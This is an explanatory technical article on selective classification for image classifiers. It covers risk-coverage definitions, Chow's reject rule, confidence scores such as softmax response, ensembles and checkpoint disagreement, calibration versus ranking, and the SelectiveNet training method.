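# Selective classification: how error falls as an image classifier is allowed to abstain

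## Classifiers that may decline to answer

Selective classification, also known by the older name classification with a reject option, lets a machine-learning classifier abstain on some inputs. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a rule that determines, for each input, whether to give the classifier's answer or abstain. A doctor, a loan officer or a slower and more expensive model must then handle the inputs on which it abstains. The remaining answers are usually wrong less often, and users care about how much the error rate falls for a given number of abstentions.

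Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets two wrong. Each label has a confidence score, and the scores determine which photographs to answer first.

| Rank | Confidence score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.98 | right |
| 3 | 0.96 | right |
| 4 | 0.94 | right |
| 5 | 0.91 | right |
| 6 | 0.85 | wrong |
| 7 | 0.77 | right |
| 8 | 0.64 | right |
| 9 | 0.52 | wrong |
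| 10 | 0.43 | right |

If the classifier answers all ten, its error rate is 20%. This is the full-coverage error, the ordinary error rate of any classifier. If it abstains whenever the score falls below a threshold of 0.60, it answers eight photographs and gets one wrong. Its coverage, the fraction of inputs it answers, is then 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answered inputs, is 1/8, or 12.5%. With the threshold at 0.80, it answers six and still gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 16.7%. At 0.90, it answers five, all correctly, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is zero.

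Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 excluded two photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly but kept the mistake at 0.85, so selective risk rose while coverage fell. Lower coverage usually brings lower selective risk, but the definitions don't guarantee it. It depends on whether the mistakes are near the bottom of the ranking. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies, and for these ten photographs it has a bump.

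### The definitions

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage and risk in the form that the field still uses. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, restate the definitions for neural networks. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The prediction function f maps an input x to a label. The selection function g maps x to 1, for an answer, or to 0, for an abstention. Inputs and their true labels y come from some distribution, and E stands for the average over it. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then

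coverage: φ(g) = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(g)

Multiplying the loss by g(x) removes mistakes on inputs where the classifier abstained. Dividing by coverage then converts the error from a share of all inputs to a share of answered inputs. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, also write the ratio as a conditional average, E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], which may be easier to remember.

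Nobody knows the distribution, so in practice one takes m labelled examples and averages over those:

empirical coverage: φ̂ = (1/m) Σ g(xᵢ)

empirical selective risk: r̂ = [(1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) · g(xᵢ)] / φ̂

For the ten photographs at threshold 0.60, the numerator of the second formula is 1/10 and the coverage is 8/10, so the risk is again 1/8. Calculating the risk requires the true labels, but coverage can be measured on unlabelled images by counting how many the classifier answers.

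In most systems g is a threshold on a confidence score, and the user picks the threshold on held-out data. If it is so high that the classifier answers nothing, selective risk becomes zero divided by zero, so papers need a convention for that case. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, plot accuracy instead of error and set it to zero at that point. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which deals with abstention in scientific reasoning, restricts its formulas to thresholds that leave at least one answer. Otherwise the two papers' definitions agree with each other and with the older ones, since an accuracy-coverage curve is a risk-coverage curve turned upside down.

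### Chow's rule

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than the terms now used for it. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each printed character into an electrical signal, and worn print or noise in the device could make one character's signal resemble another's. Chow's design had one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. Ashok Agrawala reprinted Chow's paper on the design, and its 1970 sequel, in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

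Chow assigned a loss to each kind of outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest case, a right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of d. Suppose the probability of each class given the input is known, and the largest is p. The best answer is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining is better exactly when 1 − p exceeds d, so Chow's rule is to abstain when p is below 1 − d. If the loss from an abstention is a tenth of the loss from an error, the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9.

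With n classes, a classifier that follows the rule never abstains once the penalty for abstaining, d, exceeds 1 − 1/n, because the largest class probability is always at least 1/n. This limit is 0.5 for two classes, where a random guess is wrong half the time, and 0.9 for ten.

The 1970 paper is about the trade-off itself, but Chow's error rate is the share of all inputs that are misclassified, including rejected inputs in the total, while selective risk is the share of accepted inputs only. At threshold 0.60, the ten photographs would have an error rate of 10% in Chow's sense and a selective risk of 12.5%. Dividing Chow's error rate by coverage gives selective risk. Chow also showed that under the optimal rule this error rate is at most d times the fraction accepted, which means that selective risk never exceeds d. Every input that the rule accepts has a chance of error of d or less, so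 the average over those inputs cannot be higher.

All this requires the true class probabilities, which a neural network does not supply. A network for k classes usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns k raw scores into k positive numbers that sum to 1. The network answers with the class that has the largest number, called the softmax response (SR), which is a common choice of confidence score. People often treat softmax outputs as probabilities because they look like them, but Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that some authors object to this. If the objection is right, a threshold of 0.9 on the softmax response is not equivalent to Chow's rule with d = 0.1. But a user who only wants to answer the most reliable 80% of inputs just needs scores that put the inputs in the right order.

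For more than four decades after the 1957 paper, most researchers added reject mechanisms to one learning method after another. El-Yaniv and Wiener, who adopted the term "selective classification" in 2010, observed that the literature had no general account of which combinations of risk and coverage a learner could achieve. They gave one for the noise-free case, where some function in the set the learner searches labels every input correctly. Their learner keeps all the functions that fit the training data and answers only where they all agree. It is never wrong, because the true function is among those it kept. If the set of functions is finite, the guaranteed upper bound on the fraction of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, some distributions can force any learner with a zero-error guarantee to reject everything,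 even with linear classifiers. Photographs with ambiguous content or mistaken labels fall outside the noise-free case, so researchers in image classification mainly adopted the definitions and the risk-coverage curve from this work.

### A price, a coverage or an error rate

Chow's costs are one of three ways to define a good selective classifier. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, gave all three the names that many later authors use.

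| Formulation | What the user fixes | What the classifier should optimise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-based | the price d of an abstention | lowest expected cost |
| Bounded-abstention | a target coverage c | lowest selective risk with coverage at least c |
| Bounded-improvement | a target risk r | highest coverage with selective risk at most r |

Setting a penalty for abstaining makes sense when someone can say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, but often nobody can. Pietraszek found in simulations that the number of abstentions depended heavily on the penalties entered, which is a problem if they are guesses. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper gives the example of an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how bad a handover is compared with a crash.

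Fixing the coverage makes sense when people must process the items the classifier abstains on. If 1,000 items arrive each day and the staff can check 200 by hand, the classifier may abstain on at most 20%, so the goal is the fewest errors at 80% coverage. Chow treated a version of this problem in 1957, seeking the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Fixing the risk is natural when the answers must meet a standard of quality. Pietraszek's example is a medical test that must reduce misclassification cost to a set level with as few abstentions as possible. The 2017 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv also fixes the risk, and requires the limit on error to hold with high probability.

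Vojtech Franc, Daniel Prusa and Vaclav Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that all three problems lead to the same prediction strategy. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error*, a summary of related work by Franc and Prusa, describes the strategy for the cost-based and bounded-improvement models. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected loss, r(x), then predicts that label if r(x) is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. When every error has a loss of 1, r(x) is one minus the largest class probability, and the strategy is Chow's rule again. In the cost-based model, the threshold equals the loss assigned to abstaining. In the other two, one has to work out which threshold meets the constraint.

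Each formulation therefore picks a point on the same best-possible curve, but does so by setting a different quantity. A target coverage sets the fraction of inputs to answer, and a target risk sets the average error among the answers. A penalty d for abstaining, relative to a penalty of 1 for an error, sets the error at the border, where an input that only just passes Chow's rule has a chance d of being wrong. Chow showed accordingly that the slope of the curve of error rate against rejection rate is −d. The average error among the answers is normally lower than d, since most answered inputs are easier than those at the border. A penalty of 0.1 will therefore usually give a selective risk below 10%.

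The correspondence fails when scores tie. In an example from Chow's 1970 paper, two classes are equally common, the first distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 and the second from 0.5 to 2.5. They overlap between 0.5 and 1, where the first class has probability 2/3 and the best guess is therefore wrong a third of the time. Everywhere else the class is certain. The overlap holds 3/8 of all inputs. If the penalty for abstaining is less than 1/3, the rule rejects the entire overlap, which leaves a coverage of 62.5% and no errors. If the penalty is more than 1/3, the rule answers everything and is wrong 12.5% of the time. No penalty singles out a coverage of 80%. To reach that coverage, the classifier has to abstain at random on slightly more than half of the overlap, which gives a selective risk of about 7.3%. El-Yaniv and Wiener allowed for this by letting g(x), the probability of answering, be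 any number from 0 to 1. With photographs, exact ties between scores are rare enough that a plain threshold comes close to any desired coverage.

A more serious limit is that the theorem describes a classifier that knows the class probabilities. For such a classifier, the best f is the same at every coverage and only the threshold changes. A trained network of limited capacity might do better by specialising in the inputs it will answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed SelectiveNet on that premise, for the fixed-coverage formulation.

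### Three image datasets

The experiments in *SelectiveNet* include three image-classification datasets, with the following make-up.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size used (pixels) | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 categories | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | 10 digits | 32 × 32 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 2 | 64 × 64 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

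CIFAR-10 consists of small colour images. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains cropped and aligned digits from house numbers in Google Street View. Cats vs. Dogs has 12,500 photographs of each animal, taken from a larger collection called ASIRRA. The original photographs average roughly 360 by 400 pixels, so the network's 64-by-64 input has about one pixel for every 35 in the original.

Geifman and El-Yaniv made their own stratified random split of Cats vs. Dogs, with 10,000 images of each animal for training and 2,500 of each for testing. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a new split will test on different photographs, so a small gap between two published results on this dataset may come from the split alone. The number of classes also matters when comparing thresholds. The softmax response cannot fall below 0.5 with two classes, while with ten it can fall to 0.1. A score of 0.6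 is therefore close to even odds between a cat and a dog, but may be a clear preference for one digit among ten.

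## Confidence scores, and why error falls as coverage falls

Squaring the confidence scores of the ten photographs changes 0.99 to 0.98 and 0.64 to 0.41, but it doesn't change the photographs' ranking. A user who wants eight answers still gets the same eight, one of them wrong. The threshold has to change, but the accepted photographs at each coverage stay the same, and so does the selective risk. For a fixed classifier, the risk-coverage curve therefore depends on the confidence scores only through how they rank the inputs.

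This holds for any function that keeps different scores different and in the same order. It fails for a function that rises in steps, because two inputs with different scores can end up with the same score. Histogram binning, for example, sorts the scores into a few intervals and replaces every score in an interval with a single value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification because the choice among inputs in the same interval becomes effectively random. Rounding can also create ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, which many neural networks use, 0.99999999 rounds to 1.

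### The marginal error rate

Suppose coverage falls from c₁ to c₂ and selective risk changes from R₁ to R₂. The classifier's wrong answers make up a share c₁R₁ of all inputs before the change and c₂R₂ after it. The difference is the share of inputs on which an abstention has replaced a wrong answer. Dividing it by c₁ − c₂, the size of the slice given up, gives the error rate inside that slice:

marginal error rate: M = (c₁R₁ − c₂R₂) / (c₁ − c₂)

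Solving for the change in risk gives

R₁ − R₂ = (c₁ − c₂)(M − R₁) / c₂

Everything on the right is positive except possibly M − R₁, so selective risk falls exactly when the marginal error rate M exceeds the current selective risk R₁. This means the classifier must have a higher error rate on the inputs it stops answering than on all the inputs it was answering before.

This explains the bump in the curve for the ten photographs. Between 100% and 80% coverage, the classifier gives up two labels, one of which is wrong. The marginal error rate is therefore 50%, well above the full-coverage error of 20%, so selective risk falls. Between 80% and 60%, the classifier gives up two correct labels, so the marginal error rate is zero and selective risk rises.

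If the chance of error never rises with confidence, the slice next to the threshold has an error rate at least as high as the rest of the accepted inputs, so lowering coverage cannot raise the expected risk. The curve still falls when the score puts some inputs in the wrong order, as long as each slice removed has a higher error rate than the average for the inputs the classifier was answering. As the slice gets thinner, M approaches the error rate at the threshold, which the abstention penalty d determines in Chow's rule.

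In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and counted its errors on the 10,000 test images. With the softmax response as the confidence score, the counts give these marginal error rates.

| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Errors in the next slice given up | Marginal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 425 of 1,000 | 42.5% |
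| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 185 of 1,000 | 18.5% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 55 of 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 35 of 2,000 | 1.75% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | | |

The marginal error rate is above the selective risk at every step, so selective risk keeps falling as coverage falls. But the number of correct answers discarded per avoided error rises quickly. The first thousand abstentions prevent 425 errors and discard 575 correct answers, while the third thousand prevent only 55 errors and discard 945 correct answers.

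Other networks stop improving much earlier. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with the same full-coverage accuracy of 92.9%. Averaged over five training runs, the selective risk under softmax response was 1.3% at 60% coverage, 1.4% at 50% and 1.3% at 10%. The marginal error rate between 60% and 50% coverage is roughly 0.8%, which is lower than the selective risk, so the risk rose slightly, though by no more than the variation between runs. Reducing coverage from 60% to 10% removed five sixths of the remaining answers without lowering the selective risk.

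At half coverage, the selective risk was almost nine times Gogulapati's, even though the architecture, dataset, confidence score and full-coverage accuracy were the same. The training recipes differed in the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but nobody has isolated the cause, and Gogulapati's figures come from a single training run. Still, full-coverage error does not determine how well a network's confidence ranks its answers.

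### The oracle curve and random rejection

Two reference curves help in judging a ranking. Imagine an oracle that knows which answers are wrong and rejects those before any right one. With a full-coverage error of e, a share e of all inputs gets a wrong answer. At coverage c the oracle has rejected a share 1 − c. While that share is smaller than e, everything rejected is an error, so a share e − (1 − c) of wrong answers remains among the c accepted. Dividing one by the other gives a selective risk of 1 − (1 − e)/c. Once coverage has fallen to 1 − e, no errors are left. Hence

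oracle curve: max(0, 1 − (1 − e)/c)

Gogulapati's network has an error rate of e = 0.0708 at full coverage. The oracle, which rejects misclassified images first, has a risk of 2.2% at 95% coverage and zero at 92.92% coverage or below. Its marginal error rate, the share of errors among the images it rejects next, is 100% until no errors remain.

The other reference is random rejection. A randomly chosen slice has the same expected error rate as the rest of the images, so M equals the current risk and the curve is a flat line at e. If Gogulapati's network abstained on 1,000 test images chosen at random, it would avoid about 71 of its 708 errors. With softmax response it avoided 425, and an oracle would avoid all 708.

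We should not expect any real score to reach the oracle curve, because the oracle uses information about which predictions are wrong. In Chow's example of two overlapping classes, the error at full coverage is 12.5%, so the oracle can remove every error by reducing coverage to 87.5%. The best rule that uses only the input must reduce coverage to 62.5% to do the same. Every input in the overlap has the same one-in-three chance of error, so even exact class probabilities cannot show which of them will be misclassified.

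Rabanser and Papernot bound the distance between a real curve and the oracle by a sum of terms. These cover this kind of irreducible noise, the limits of the network, sampling noise in a finite test set, imperfect training or a change in the data, and ranking error. Ranking error is how much more accurate the classifier is on the fraction c of inputs it is truly most likely to get right than on the fraction c it actually accepts. Replacing the confidence score without changing the rest of the network can reduce ranking error, but it can't make an ambiguous photograph clear or correct a wrong label.

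### Ranking and calibration

People often call a network's confidence good or bad without saying whether they mean its ranking or its calibration. Calibration is the match between confidence and observed accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers that a calibrated classifier gives with confidence 0.9 are right.

A classifier's confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking images usefully, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier is right 93% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.93. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which images to reject because they are all the same. Gogulapati's network was overconfident, with an average softmax response of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% on 1,000 held-out images. Yet 700 of its 708 test errors were in the half of the test set with the lower softmax responses.

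Gogulapati also built scores that estimate the probability of an error. One combined softmax response with entropy, a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are. Another added the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of the predicted class. Adding the distance reduced the average gap between estimated and observed error rates from 0.026 to 0.019, but it worsened the ranking of images, raising the number of errors in the most trusted half of the test set from 8 to 34. The reduction in the gap is small and rests on few errors, so it may be noise. The increase in errors is far larger than the choice of test images could explain.

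Temperature scaling, probably the most widely used way of calibrating a network after training, shows how the two properties interact. It divides all the logits, the raw scores that enter the softmax layer, by a single positive number T. Write dₖ for the gap between the largest logit and that of another class k. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by its largest term gives

softmax response at temperature T: 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dₖ/T))

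where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. With two classes there is only one gap. A bigger gap means a higher response whatever the temperature, so changing T cannot reorder the images. (Entropy depends only on the larger probability in that case, so it gives the same order as well.) On Cats vs. Dogs, temperature scaling can change the threshold but leaves the softmax-response curve where it was.

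With ten classes there are nine gaps, and the order can change. Consider two images whose gaps are as follows.

| Image | Gaps to the other nine classes | Response at T = 1 | Response at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | one gap of 1, eight of 20 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | nine gaps of 4 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Image A has one class that scores close to its top class, while image B has nine that score well below its top class. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with much lower scores, and B has more of them, so B's confidence drops below A's.

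How much this matters depends on how one picks T. People usually choose the value that best fits the probabilities to held-out labels. Rabanser and Papernot did this for three architectures on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Calibration improved, but the distance to the oracle curve hardly changed. Choosing T to improve the ranking itself can help much more.

### Repairing a poor score after training

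In *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested confidence scores that need only a trained network's logits. They took 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and split its validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They measured the area between each classifier's curve and the oracle's, scaled so that the oracle gets 0 and random rejection gets 1.

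EfficientNet-V2-XL was one of the worst cases. It had high accuracy, but its softmax response was poor at identifying its errors and scored 0.44. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.35 when the temperature was tuned for calibration, and to 0.20 when it was tuned for the area under the risk-coverage curve.

The best result for this network, 0.17, came from dropping the softmax and dividing the largest logit by the overall size of the logits:

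g(x) = maxₖ zₖ / ‖z‖ₚ, where ‖z‖ₚ = (Σ |zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Only the exponent p needs tuning, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to come close to the best value. The method works because of the division, which in effect gives each image its own temperature. The largest logit alone scored 0.77, not far from random.

Such repairs gave considerable gains on 58 of the 84 networks. For the rest, softmax response was already about as good as any score computed from the logits. On VGG16, an older network, softmax response scored 0.184. No alternative was noticeably better, and the normalised largest logit was slightly worse, at 0.202. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend checking on held-out data whether a new score helps, and keeping softmax response if it doesn't. After the repairs, a network's accuracy almost determined its rank among the 84 by area under the curve.

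They also looked at what the poorly ranking networks had in common. To their surprise, networks whose softmax responses were nearly all very high tended to rank well, and the repairs mainly helped networks with more evenly spread responses. Overconfidence was therefore not a useful warning of bad ranking. They found this pattern among networks trained for ImageNet, and it doesn't explain the flat stretch in the CIFAR-10 curve above.

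### How the common scores work, and what they cost

**Softmax response** requires no extra computation, because the network already computes it in the forward pass (one run of the image through the network) that classifies the image.

**Entropy** uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches ln 10, about 2.3, when ten classes share it equally. High entropy means low confidence, so the classifier abstains when H is above a threshold. Suppose two images both have a softmax response of 0.6. If the first has the remaining 0.4 on one other class, its entropy is 0.67, and if the second has it spread evenly over the other nine, its entropy is 1.55. The first image therefore ranks as more confident by entropy, even though the two tie on softmax response.

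Such differences rarely matter on CIFAR-10, where the classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class for most images. In Gogulapati's experiment, the two scores ranked the test images almost identically. At 90% coverage, 281 errors remained with entropy and 283 with softmax response, and the counts were equal at 80%, 70% and 50%. The scores can differ more with 1,000 classes. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, before any repair, Cattelan and Silva measured 0.60 for entropy and 0.44 for softmax response. Entropy adds no significant computation either.

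**Monte Carlo dropout** needs a network trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The switching normally stops after training, but to compute this score one leaves it on, runs the same image through the network several times, and records the largest softmax output of each run. Ding, Cao and Luo (2023), in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*, define the score as minus the variance of those values, so more variation means lower confidence. They consider running time its main drawback. The score needs no new training, but twenty runs per image require twenty forward passes. The extra computation may not reduce error: in an experiment by Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, the error on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage was 2.87% with Monte Carlo dropout and 2.78% with softmax response.

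**A deep ensemble** is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the training images. For each image, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities for each class, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as the confidence score. Its predictions can differ from those of any single member, so an ensemble changes the classifier as well as the ranking of images by confidence.

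Averaging makes high confidence harder to reach. If five networks give a label an average probability of at least 0.99, each must have given it at least 0.95, because their shortfalls from 1 add up to no more than 0.05. When one network is confident in a wrong label, the others usually don't all give that label such a high probability, so the average stays below 0.99.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the benefit of an ensemble comes from the images on which its members disagree. They trained ensembles of five VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, among other datasets, and measured how far the members' probabilities differed on each test image. They then built a hybrid that used the ensemble on the half of the images with the most disagreement and a single member on the other half. The hybrid's risk-coverage curve almost matched the full ensemble's, but when they swapped the halves, it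 almost matched the single member's. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the images on which the members disagreed most.

They also proved that an ensemble has a lower selective risk than a single member at every coverage below some limit. The proof assumes that the members agree exactly on one group of inputs and differ on another, that errors are more common in the group where they differ, and that a single member is sometimes highly confident in both groups. The theorem does not give a value for the limit. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the ensemble was better at all coverages. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and storage of a single network, and five times the computation per image.

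**Checkpoint disagreement** tries to get some of the same benefit from a single training run. Many people already save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Rabanser and colleagues start from the observation that networks settle on easy images early in training and keep changing their answers on hard ones. Given T checkpoints, the last being the finished network, their method handles a new image as follows:

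1. Run the image through every checkpoint and note each predicted label.
2. Set aₜ = 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the finished network, and aₜ = 0 if it agrees.
3. Give checkpoint t the weight vₜ = (t/T)ᵏ, so that late disagreements count for more.
4. Add up the weighted disagreements: g(x) = Σ vₜaₜ.
5. Give the finished network's answer if g(x) is no higher than the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

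A high g(x) means low confidence, whereas a high softmax response means high confidence. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, an image on which only the first three checkpoints disagree gets 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. An image on which only the ninth disagrees gets 0.81, so the classifier abstains on the second image sooner. With k = 0, all disagreements would count equally. Values of k from 1 to 3 worked best.

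The 2022 version of the work used a different formula. It weighted disagreements by 1 − tᵏ, with k = 0.05, and averaged them instead of summing them, so a high value meant the classifier should answer. Published results for "training dynamics" on SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs come from that version and do not measure the 2025 method.

In the 2025 experiments, checkpoint disagreement performed about as well as an ensemble of ten networks, and combining the two did better. The method doesn't lengthen training, but it requires storing the checkpoints and running each new image through them. Ten checkpoints were enough when the classifier rejected at most 30% to 50% of its inputs, but more helped at lower coverage. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula, because every image with no disagreements scores zero, and adding checkpoints breaks some of those ties.

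| Score | Networks trained | Networks stored | Forward passes per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | one per random run |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M | M | M |
| Checkpoint disagreement, T checkpoints | 1 | T | T |

With ten checkpoints, the method therefore takes as much compute to run as a ten-network ensemble, and it saves compute only in training. It also relies on wrong predictions changing between checkpoints, which doesn't always happen. According to the 2022 paper, a network can settle on the wrong label, and it can also correctly classify an image on which its checkpoints never agreed.

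### Confident errors

A threshold is least effective against errors with a high softmax response, and accurate classifiers make such errors too. *CropCop* (2026) describes a model that recognises 120 classes of plant health. In a version compressed to run on small devices, 82 wrong predictions had a softmax response above 0.95. Of these, 18 were above 0.99 and none was above 0.999. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would reject 64 of the 82 errors, along with every correct prediction between those values.

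Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give a geometric reason why softmax response misses such cases. Just before it computes the logits, a network represents the image as a list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, has 768 of them. Softmax response is a single number, so for any given image it changes fastest along one direction in feature space. A small movement along any of the 767 perpendicular directions barely changes it. Two images can therefore have equal softmax responses but quite different features. This shows only that the features can hold information that softmax response misses, and experiments are needed to find out whether that information helps predict errors.

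Their method, CANARY, looks for it in what remains of the features after removing the 512 directions in which they vary most. The reasoning is that those directions mostly separate the classes, which softmax response already reflects. CANARY then measures the distance from the new image's remainder to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for its predicted class. To combine this distance with softmax response, CANARY converts each into a percentile relative to its values on correctly classified held-out images, then takes a weighted sum of the percentiles' logarithms. Softmax response receives between 70% and 95% of the weight, depending on the network.

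Shin and Kim tested this on five ImageNet networks, each under 77 kinds of altered or unusual images. The combined score was at least as good as softmax response in 382 of the 385 cases, measured by the area between the curve and the oracle's. Most gains were modest. For ViT-B/16, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545. For EfficientNet-B4, where softmax response was weaker, it rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406. The extra computation took about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and the stored training features took 0.6 gigabytes.

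Distance in feature space is not a safe confidence score by itself. On ViT-B/16, one established method of this kind scored 0.42 on the same measure, below the 0.5 that random order gets. Gogulapati found that distance to the average features of the predicted class ranked CIFAR-10 errors worse than softmax response did. Adding this distance to the other scores caused the jump from 8 to 34 errors in the trusted half.

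Differences in method could reconcile the two results. Gogulapati measured distance using all the features, and Shin and Kim found that this kind of distance was largely redundant when combined with softmax response. Gogulapati also had 1,000 reference images, while Shin and Kim had the ImageNet training set. Redundancy is probably not the whole explanation, because Gogulapati's distance had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with softmax response. Much of what the distance added may have been noise.

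CANARY helped less on the smaller networks common in CIFAR experiments. With a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it raised the chance of a correct ordering from 0.7915 to 0.7959, and with a second network from 0.7871 to 0.7882. The part of the features that it relies on carried little information about errors in these networks. CANARY also cannot detect an error in any network when an image's features are entirely typical of the wrong class. For example, if a photograph of a cat has features entirely typical of dogs, it lies close to the training dogs in every direction, so its distance does not indicate an error.

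## Networks trained to abstain

The confidence scores described so far rank the answers of a network trained to classify every image. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate the case for specialising instead with an exam. It has one question on each of ten topics, and students choose five to answer. Alice revises only the five easiest topics and Bob revises all ten, so Alice will probably get the higher grade.

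Nobody knows in advance which images will be easy for a network to classify, so a method that trains for abstention must learn which images to abstain on while the network is still learning to classify them. Four methods from 2019 and 2020 do this in different ways.

### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet has a main body, which turns an image into features, and three output heads, which are small groups of layers that take those features as input. The prediction head f outputs class probabilities. The selection head g outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier answers only when that number is high enough. The auxiliary head h also outputs class probabilities but is used only in training. In the image experiments, the main body was a VGG-16 network, and the selection head had a hidden layer of 512 units.

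Training works through many small adjustments to the network's weights, so it needs quantities that change smoothly. Coverage therefore becomes the average of the selection outputs. In place of a count of errors, the risk uses a smooth loss ℓ. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The selective loss is then

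L₍f,g₎ = r̂ + λ · max(0, c − φ̂)²

where r̂ = Σ ℓᵢg(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ) is the selective risk, φ̂ is the coverage and c is the target coverage. The second term is a penalty for falling short of the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set its weight λ to 32, which they found large enough to hold the coverage up throughout training.

Suppose the target is 0.8 and there are four training images. Three are easy, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and selection outputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The fourth is hard, with a loss of 2.0. The selective loss depends on the hard image's selection output as follows.

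| Selection output for the hard image | Coverage | Selective risk | Penalty | Selective loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.534 | 0 | 0.534 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.437 | 0.080 | 0.517 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 0.320 | 0.645 |

Lowering the hard image's selection output from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the risk by slightly more than it raises the penalty, but lowering it further to 0.2 raises the penalty by more than it reduces the risk. A better solution is to raise the outputs of the three easy images to 1. The hard image can then have an output of 0.2 at a coverage of exactly 0.80, and the selective loss is only 0.31. In this way, training separates the selection outputs of easy and hard images.

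Raising an image's selection output lowers the risk term if the image's loss is below the current weighted average, and raises the risk term if the loss is above that average. This is the same as the earlier condition on the marginal error rate, except that it uses a smooth loss instead of a count of errors.

The penalty can only raise coverage, and it is zero once coverage reaches the target. Only the risk term can lower an image's selection output. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, point out that the risk term can also become very small. On a fairly simple dataset, a network can reach nearly 100% accuracy on its training images. Even images that resemble the ones it will later get wrong then have small losses, so the selection head has little to learn from.

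The auxiliary head is there to deal with a problem at the other end of training. An image with a selection output near zero contributes almost nothing to the selective loss, so the prediction head learns almost nothing from it. If that happens early, the network may abandon images that it would have found easy after a few more passes through the data. Geifman and El-Yaniv write that without the auxiliary head the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the training set before it had built accurate low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong subset. The auxiliary loss L_h is the plain average of ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), which counts every image equally and ignores coverage. Because h shares the main body with the other heads, the features have to serve all the images. The total loss is

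L = αL₍f,g₎ + (1 − α)L_h

with α = 0.5 in every experiment, a value that Geifman and El-Yaniv did not tune.

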